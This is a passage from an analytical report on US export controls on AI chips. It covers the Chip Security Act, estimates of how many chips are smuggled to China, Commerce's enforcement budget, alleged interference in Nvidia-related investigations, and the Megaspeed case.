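The June text of the bill is looser than the tracking mandate that news reports usually describe. It would require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Reply-time measurement would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or periodic statements from an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers, so inspections alone could satisfy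 the law in some places.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that audits need only be "periodic". Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise but is right about the wording, which Commerce could fix in the rules.

The June text also has weaker reporting requirements. The 2025 draft required licence holders to tell BIS promptly about credible signs of diversion or tampering. Under Huizenga's later wording, the final rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Without that duty, BIS could learn of a failed check months after the operator did.

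The bill would let Commerce keep a register of the location and current user of each exported AI chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. This might be the most useful part for investigators, who now have to reconstruct such records company by company. The requirement would cover chips already abroad only if someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country. A breach would count as a violation of ECRA, so the usual fines would apply.

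### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia now plans to impose its own location software on foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least on new chips.

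The association also complained about cost, calling the features "complex, costly, and unproven". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports this complaint, and also that GeoComply, a company that works on location checks, had signed a letter in favour. GeoComply might gain business from such a law, just as chip companies might lose some. Measuring a reply time costs little once the software exists, and the bill does not direct Commerce to require new hardware. Inspections and paperwork are likely to be more burdensome, partly because they cause delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. But Rudometkin was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those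 customers get approval.

The security objection is more serious. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. That is a good argument against a kill switch, but location verification does not need one. A server can time a chip's signed reply without seeing the customer's data or being able to stop the chip. The June text also provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or anything else that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, though this provision does not forbid Commerce from doing so. Any additional software can have flaws, which is presumably why the bill requires Commerce to study whether each method creates new vulnerabilities.

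The association also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy others. The worry has some basis, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, after American politicians had called for tracking. Supporters of the bill reply that verified chips could go to more countries, and the bill would have Commerce recommend where controls could loosen for chips that carry a mechanism. Commerce could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. Nobody has good evidence yet on how many buyers would leave. Nvidia's new requirement will provide some evidence, because neoclouds that dislike it can try to buy elsewhere.

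### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that the Senate bill's managers would include the Chip Security Act in their package of amendments, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. That same week, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost.

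*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico reporting relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Bloomberg expected the combined text within days.

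The Act had not become law by 5 December, and its final wording could still differ from the June text. If the one-year deadline stays in the Act, exporters may not have to comply until the end of 2027. That would be about ten months after the one-year period for which Peters promised more cases.

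## Estimating how many chips reach China

Peters gave Congress no figure for how many chips smugglers move, and his caseload is hard to interpret without one. By the end of 2026, American prosecutors had brought cases covering roughly $2.6 billion worth of AI chips and servers. That is about half the trade if smugglers moved $5 billion worth in all, but about a twentieth if they moved $50 billion worth, in which case a few more cases a year would hardly matter.

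Researchers outside government have tried to make their own estimates. They mostly count in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed at 8-bit calculations with that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one, a B200 as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit ignores memory, so it understates the capability of the H20, which may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

### Counting sellers in China

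The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first serious estimates. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. It expected smuggling to become larger and better organised after that.

Much more evidence was available by 2025, because selling chips under US export controls is not illegal inside China and dealers advertise them. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

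CNAS then multiplied a plausible number of dealers by plausible yearly sales per dealer. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 17,000 to 770,000.

The research institute Epoch AI updated the method in April 2026. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It uses a higher ceiling for April to July 2025, when Washington was blocking the H20 and the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom a reporter could find. The resulting estimate is 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

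The number of dealers in this estimate is better supported than the sales per dealer, which are close to guesswork. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. The estimate can be too high because several dealers may advertise the same server or sell it to one another. It can also be too low because a company that arranges its own smuggling has no reason to advertise.

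### Adding up known cases

Epoch also made a separate estimate, starting with chips that left the legal supply chain. It listed twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases supply nearly nine-tenths of that total, and both are disputed or incomplete:

- **Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents).** Prosecutors accuse people at this American server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. They say most of the servers went on to China, but they specify only $510 million worth as having arrived.
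- **Megaspeed (111,000).** This is Epoch's conversion of about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the Singaporean company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

Epoch allowed for these doubts by counting as little as half of the Supermicro servers and possibly none of the missing Megaspeed chips.

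A list of known cases leaves out smugglers who were never caught, so Epoch scaled its total up. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, though anything from 10 to 80 per cent seemed possible. It based the one-quarter figure partly on research into how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The scaled-up estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

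Counts based only on public documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It warned that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

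### Missing servers and mismatched customs records

Another method compares how many chips a company or country imported with how many it can account for. Grunewald reports that OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to the Supermicro case, received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. A little-known firm is unlikely to have been using such a large share of the country's capacity.

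Counting the servers missing from data centres tends to overestimate how many chips reach China, because a missing server isn't necessarily there. It may be in a warehouse, which is where Nvidia says Megaspeed's missing servers are. The method can also underestimate the number if a smuggler leaves empty cases for an inspector to count.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 160,000 H100-equivalents.

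That figure is the most the gap can account for, since some of the servers may be ordinary ones. Trading partners' records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they were last loaded. But the comparison covers only one route and misses anything that smugglers didn't declare or declared as something else.

### Working back from AI models

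Researchers can also ask how much hardware China's AI industry must have, given what it produces. Nick Corvino did this for the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Running chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
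2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 for this work.
3. Training new models needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

The last step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work, so the 20 per cent should apply only to those that are running. Training uses about 34,000 chips on average over the year. Adding the 237,000 and dividing by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

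Even without that problem, the method is a poor way to estimate smuggling, because you can't tell from a model how its developer got the chips. The number of smuggled chips has to be estimated by subtracting the other sources from the total. Aqib Zakaria, in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counted about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally, 904,000 made in China and 1,026,000 rented abroad, for a total of 2.39 million. Subtracting that from Corvino's estimate of 2.8 million leaves 410,000. But Corvino's range is 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so the remainder could be anything from less than zero to 3.2 million.

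### The main estimates

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from known cases | to end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers | to end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

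The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Zakaria used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and added a projection for 2025, while Epoch modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the later estimates contain some of the same error. Epoch's combined range is also narrower than the range from its dealer method alone, which is justified only if the errors in its two methods are largely unrelated.

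A single news story can change these estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power, which ChinaTalk puts at 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia made only part of that stock. If it made 60 per cent, smugglers took about 5.5 per cent of its output, or between 2.4 and 13 per cent across Epoch's range. Although that is a small share of Nvidia's output, Epoch's median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026.

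None of the estimates in the table includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Zakaria puts those at about a million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, so renting probably gives China more computing power than smuggling does. Renting was also generally legal before the November 2026 rule. Adding smuggled and rented chips together, as Grunewald does in estimating that they make up almost half of China's AI computing power, therefore measures China's access to American chips rather than the amount of crime.

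Press reports sometimes blur the difference between supplying chips to China and supplying access to them. In November 2026 The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* linked at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a network around Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive. Grunewald, citing that report, says the network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. If they were mostly H100s and H200s, as Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports, this network alone would account for more than a third of Epoch's median. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), a third-hand account, says the network supplied either chips or access to them, and that the account did not establish how much was physically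 in China. The 240,000 figure is therefore better treated as an allegation.

### How much of the trade prosecutors have reached

Dividing the value of the chips in American prosecutions by the value of all smuggled chips gives a rough measure of enforcement. For the total, Epoch's dealer estimate is better than its estimate from known cases, which already assumes that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. Using the estimate from known cases would mostly reproduce that assumption.

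The Supermicro case accounts for $2.5 billion. Three smaller American cases on Epoch's list involve about 3,800 chips between them, worth roughly $0.1 billion, which brings the total to $2.6 billion. For the price, two other cases on the list work out at $25,000 per H100, and the Supermicro servers at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, because Blackwell chips give more computing power for the money. A round $20,000 gives these results:

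| Smuggled through 2025, H100-equivalents | Value | Share in American prosecutions |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 (low) | $4.6 billion | 57% |
| 700,000 (median) | $14 billion | 19% |
| 2.3 million (high) | $46 billion | 6% |

These are manufacturers' prices. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times as much, which helps explain why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. Mixing manufacturers' prices with smuggled-chip prices would distort the share.

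The 19 per cent depends almost entirely on the Supermicro case. When Peters testified in February 2026, prosecutors had not yet charged anyone over the Supermicro servers, and the same calculation would have given less than 1 per cent. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors specifically trace to China gives about 4 per cent. The 19 per cent is evidence that American authorities have found at least one very large scheme, but it does not mean that a smuggler has a one-in-five chance of being caught. It also does not mean that the authorities stopped the chips, since the $510 million worth reached China in the spring of 2025, nearly a year before the charges.

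It also doesn't measure how well Peters has kept his promise, because the estimates stop at the end of 2025. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If smugglers kept the same share of a market growing at that rate, they would move far more computing power in 2026 than in 2025, and prosecutors would need much bigger cases to cover the same fraction of it.

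### Did DeepSeek train on smuggled Blackwells?

A senior Trump administration official, whom Reuters did not name, made the claim that Huizenga raised at Peters's hearing. The official said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Because Inner Mongolia is in China, the claim is about smuggling rather than renting chips abroad.

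The official would not tell Reuters how the US government knew, or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to American export controls but did not address the chips. In December 2025, The Information had reported a similar story about smugglers who set up data centres for inspection and then took them apart. Nvidia called such smuggling "farfetched" at the time but said it pursued every tip.

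The claim remains unproven because nobody has published evidence that outsiders can check. But an official with access to intelligence may well be right, and Quartz reported separately that the administration was investigating whether DeepSeek had used intermediaries to get restricted chips.

It would also be little help in estimating the size of the trade. DeepSeek disclosed that training an earlier model, V3, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. About 1,900 chips could do that in two months. Even if the newer model took ten times as much computing, roughly 8,000 B200s could train it in the same time, which is a small part of any estimate in the table.

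Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is better documented. According to Chinese financing filings reported by Bloomberg and cited by Grunewald, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a company that distributes drones. An online liquor retailer's subsidiary had sold that company the machines, according to the filings, which Moonshot disputes.

### Nvidia's changing account

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Nvidia repeated the claim that year, and Tom's Hardware contrasted it with what it called a healthy black market in China.

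Huang's later testimony makes the denial look worse. He told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after he said there was no evidence of diversion. He explained that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors examine some boxes in its data centres, as Mollman reported. The investigation and Megaspeed's apparent reluctance are evidence that diversion may be happening, though not proof.

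In early November 2026, Huang was still saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald. A month later, he told the Senate that "regretfully" computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. NPR reported that this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled investors and the public. "It was not a lie," he replied, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His reply covered only Megaspeed, but his earlier statements raised a broader question because Nvidia had denied seeing evidence of diversion by anyone. He can believe without contradiction that Megaspeed is innocent and that others are smuggling, but he has not explained what changed his mind about the others.

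## Pursuing an investigation: staff, money and alleged interference

In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that Huang defended to the Senate. By early December 2026 BIS had put it on the Entity List, but the Justice Department had announced no charges. A shortage of agents may be one reason such cases take so long. People familiar with the agents' work say that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and his deputies also hindered it in 2025. The Commerce Department denies this.

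### From a lead to a case

Analysts in Export Enforcement's Office of Enforcement Analysis look for suspicious patterns in shipping data, licence records and intelligence. They pass leads to special agents in the separate Office of Export Enforcement, who investigate them. Agents can also open an investigation after a tip, a failed end-use check or a company's own disclosure.

An investigation usually begins with sales records, which the EAR require exporters to keep for five years and produce when BIS asks. Agents can then compare what a seller shipped with what the buyer declared. If someone refuses to produce records, Commerce can subpoena documents or testimony and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Agents can also interview witnesses, hold cargo, search premises with a judge's warrant and make arrests. They have no police powers abroad, so they depend on local authorities when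 a case runs through Singapore or Malaysia.

A case can stop at several points:

| Decision | Who makes it | Why the case may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Supervisors in Export Enforcement | The lead is weak, or no agent is free |
| Issue a subpoena | Officials using power delegated by the commerce secretary | A superior refuses, or tells the agents to wait |
| Settle for a civil penalty | The assistant secretary, now Peters | The evidence is thin, or a warning letter seems enough |
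| Bring criminal charges | Justice Department prosecutors | They doubt they can prove that the seller acted wilfully |
| Add a company to the Entity List | A committee of several departments | The committee does not agree, or Commerce does not move |

ECRA gives the enforcement powers to the commerce secretary, who delegates them to other officials. The secretary, or the under secretary who runs BIS, can therefore lawfully set priorities, ask to see sensitive letters before they go out, and take agents off a case. This makes improper interference hard to recognise from outside, because whether an order is improper depends more on the reason for it than on who gave it. An official who drops a case because the evidence is weak may leave much the same records as one who drops it to please a company.

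Taking a case to the Justice Department weakens that control. Prosecutors can gather evidence with grand jury subpoenas, which Commerce officials cannot veto, and can have FBI agents investigate. Commerce still decides how much time its own agents spend on the case.

The End-User Review Committee decides by majority vote which companies to add to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. They need specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe a company poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy, which is far less than a prosecutor has to prove. Peters can also act without the other departments if he can show that a violation is imminent, by issuing a temporary denial order that cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days.

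### Staff and money

Export Enforcement had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025. The administration asked Congress to increase it by 123 per cent for 2026, according to Peters, which would have made it about $194 million. Congress instead raised the budget of BIS as a whole by 23 per cent, from about $191 million, an increase of about $44 million. If Export Enforcement got a proportionate share, it now has about $107 million. Even if it got the entire increase, it has about $131 million, and its budget grew by only two-fifths as much as the administration wanted.

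For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration has asked for about $450 million for BIS and more than 300 additional enforcement staff. If each employee costs roughly $300,000 in pay, travel, equipment and office space, $87 million supports about 290 people, so the additional staff would roughly double the 2025 total.

Peters's written testimony did not give his headcount, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring the hiring he promised. New agents need months of training, and longer to learn how to trace a shipment through front companies, so anyone Peters hired in the spring of 2026 will probably have contributed little to the cases he promised by February 2027.

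Peters also argued that enforcement pays for itself. In fiscal 2025 it brought in $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total, about $278 million, was over three times the enforcement budget. But BIS cannot spend the fines on agents, and the $140 million Cadence settlement was equal to about half the total. In a year without a case that large, the total would be much lower even if agents worked just as hard.

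### The allegation of interference

The most serious accusation against Commerce's leaders came in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published on 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified. Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others in 2025 that they began taking cases to the FBI, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had "ground virtually to a halt".

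CBS relied on four people familiar with Export Enforcement, according to Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026). One of them said "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang and Tim Teter, its general counsel. A former official said "cases died inside Commerce". Another Commerce official said investigations of some high-volume chip exporters "just went away, and nothing happened".

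These quotations describe what became of the cases but don't identify any subpoena or referral that a superior refused. An earlier Bloomberg report, also relayed by Raw Story, describes a more specific restriction. In the summer of 2025, BIS staff had to start sending all requests concerning Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary. Agents on a chip-smuggling case are likely to want Nvidia's sales records early on, so whoever controls those requests can slow many cases at once. The order could have an innocent purpose, such as preventing several field offices from sending one company overlapping demands. Commerce had not said who gave the order, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026).

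One of CBS's sources also said that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* reported that Teter was leading Nvidia's campaign to sell more chips to China. Frequent contact proves little by itself, since a licence applicant has good reason to call the licensing agency. But Kessler oversees both the officials who rule on export licences and the agents who investigate violations, so the same official could give Nvidia the licences it wanted and decide how hard to look into where its chips went.

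The sources' account of the FBI's role has some support from elsewhere in the administration. *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate* (Caputo and Kight, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official, who said that Commerce rebuffed FBI agents who wanted to interview Kessler as a witness, not a target. The official said the agents had finally interviewed him in recent weeks.

A former law enforcement official told CBS that Commerce's agents, not the FBI, began the case against people at Supermicro, the server maker. "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up," the official said. That overstates the point, because Commerce and Justice set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in 2023 so that their agents could work on this kind of case together. Unless someone can show why the agents called in the FBI, its involvement is weak evidence of obstruction.

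### What Commerce says

Lutnick's spokesman told CBS that any allegation that Lutnick interfered in cases was "completely false". Caputo and Kight reported that the Commerce Department called the claim that it had impeded the FBI a "ridiculous accusation". The department said it and the Justice Department "consistently work together" to bring cases to "a swift and successful conclusion", and that Kessler had "made export controls stronger than ever". Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

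Some of the known facts fit the department's account. Its agents started the Supermicro and Megaspeed investigations, and both went to the Justice Department, where strong criminal cases should go. Investigators also close cases when the evidence is poor, or merge them when several leads turn out to concern one network. A bureau as short of staff as Peters described would have had to set some cases aside whatever its leaders wanted.

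But the denial is general and gives no details of how many investigations involving Nvidia chips were open at the beginning of 2025, how many were open at the end, or what happened to the rest. The accusations are also open to doubt, because the accusers are anonymous, some have left the government and may hold grudges, and different news organisations may have talked to the same few people. Interference with some cases is plausible, since the reports include specific restrictions as well as complaints, but the figure of 50 or 60 comes from only one person.

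The accusations are against Lutnick and Kessler, not Peters, who was not yet in office for most of 2025. He may still face questions about what followed. Cameron reports in *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* that Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, favours subpoenas for Kessler and the bureau's assistant secretaries, who include Peters, to establish who decided against listing Megaspeed earlier.

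If the allegation is true, 2025 is a poor baseline for judging Peters's promise of more cases. Because dozens of investigations stalled that year, the number of cases would be easy to increase, and some of the "new" ones would be old investigations that had resumed. Prosecutions could also rise because agents had bypassed their own department, in which case the department would deserve little credit for the increase.

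### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power for AI and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. It dates from 2023, when the Chinese games company 7Road spun off a Singaporean subsidiary, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026). The separation mattered because, from that November, the headquarters test would have required a licence to sell Nvidia's best chips to a 7Road subsidiary.

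Supermicro supplied Megaspeed with servers containing Nvidia chips. American officials suspected that Megaspeed was helping to move chips into China. To prove illegal exports, investigators must show that the machines themselves moved, or that a Chinese parent still controlled the buyer. A list of Chinese customers would not be enough, because renting them computing power was generally legal until November 2026.

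Commerce and Justice published a timeline of the investigation on 17 November 2026, as The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reported. Put together with Singapore's account and the press reports, it looks like this:

| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Commerce and Justice |
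| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. Commerce agents carry out an end-use check with Singaporean officers and interview Alice Huang, then chief executive | Commerce and Justice |
| June 2025 | Singapore takes Alice Huang's passport | Singapore |
| July 2025 | Singapore asks the Justice Department and the FBI for help | Singapore |
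| Summer 2025 | Teter calls Kessler, and BIS staff then have to send requests about Nvidia through Kessler | Bloomberg |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the agents on the case | New York Times |
| Late 2025 | Commerce's work on the case stops, and Justice takes over | New York Times |
| February 2026 | Singapore returns the passport | Singapore |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the Entity List addition | BIS |

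Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, according to the Bloomberg report. Jensen Huang has since admitted an affair with her. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called. China denies allegations that she spied for it. Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information.

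Teter's email caused more trouble inside Commerce than the call. Companies' lawyers often contact investigators, but Teter told the agents that Kessler, their superior, had given him permission to contact them. Some agents thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Commerce then handed the case to the Justice Department to protect the case, the newspaper's sources said.

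Commerce and Justice gave no such reason in their joint statement, which said only that Justice "took the lead role in the criminal investigation". The two accounts are compatible, and the investigation continued in both. If the newspaper's sources are right, the transfer may have saved it. The sources described the transfer as quick, but the email dates from August and the newspaper dates the halt to late 2025, so it is unclear whether the case left Commerce before or after Peters arrived.

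Singapore's inquiry concerns possibly inaccurate declarations about Megaspeed's business, and it wanted information from Supermicro, an American company outside its police's jurisdiction. Its home affairs ministry complained on 12 November that the United States had provided little help, according to Garekar (2026), *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Singapore eventually gave Alice Huang a stern warning, let her leave and barred her from returning. By then it had held her passport for eight months, according to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*.

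Singapore sent its requests to the Justice Department and the FBI, so the lack of help was not necessarily BIS's fault. But American agents had needed Singapore's cooperation to inspect Megaspeed only a month before those requests. Foreign police who receive no help in return may be slower to arrange the next visit.

### The delay in listing Megaspeed

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC in November that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that "commerce has the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it at a White House meeting. Commerce says the confrontation never happened. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who had pushed for the listing, named State, the Treasury and the Pentagon as supporters.

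Those departments would have held three of the committee's five votes, formally enough to add a company over Commerce's objection. But Commerce runs the process in practice, because it chairs the committee and BIS writes and publishes the rule, which is presumably what Bessent meant by the pen. If his account is right, Commerce could keep Megaspeed off the list by not acting, without having to win a vote.

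Commerce may have waited because a listing warns the company, which might then hide chips or destroy records. But American agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, so the company had known about the investigation for 17 months by the time BIS acted. Wilcox told Cameron that Commerce should have listed the company "the moment an investigation started". That goes too far, because an investigation can begin with one odd shipment and the committee needs specific facts to list a company. It is harder to explain why Commerce waited most of a year after the Justice Department took over a criminal inquiry.

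The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). BIS had therefore gone nearly all of Peters's time in office without using one of its quickest ways to cut off a suspected diverter.

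Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the listing, so it mainly affects other suppliers, and the spare parts and software updates that keep existing servers running. The listing does not recover chips that have already gone to China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, also on the list, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues, Bot Mutiny reported. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed by choice, but its online directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner when BIS acted, according to Faisal.

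### The Senate inquiry

Lutnick had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, but said on 1 December that he would not. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling", according to Hilden's *Knives out as GOP senator demands Trump official 'immediately resign'*. Scott told Commerce to keep every document about Nvidia and Megaspeed, and summoned Kessler. The next day Lutnick asked for a transcribed interview instead of a public hearing. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, replied that Lutnick should testify publicly and under oath, or resign.

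Caputo and Kight reported that the committee voted unanimously on 3 December to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick fails to appear at a public hearing on 17 December. Lutnick had blamed the White House for his attempt to avoid the hearing, but a White House official said this was untrue.

Senators also want to know whether Commerce's treatment of Nvidia benefited the Lutnick family's businesses and investments. The department says Lutnick has "fully complied" with his ethics agreement. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Kessler of having "outsourced" oversight of Nvidia's chips to Nvidia.

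The documents Scott told Commerce to keep may be more useful than the testimony. Case files should show when agents opened and closed each investigation, which requests they sent to Kessler, and how long they waited for an answer. Senators can ask Lutnick the same questions on 17 December, but they will have little time to follow up before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. House Democrats have signalled they will then begin their own investigation.

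## Prosecuting smugglers

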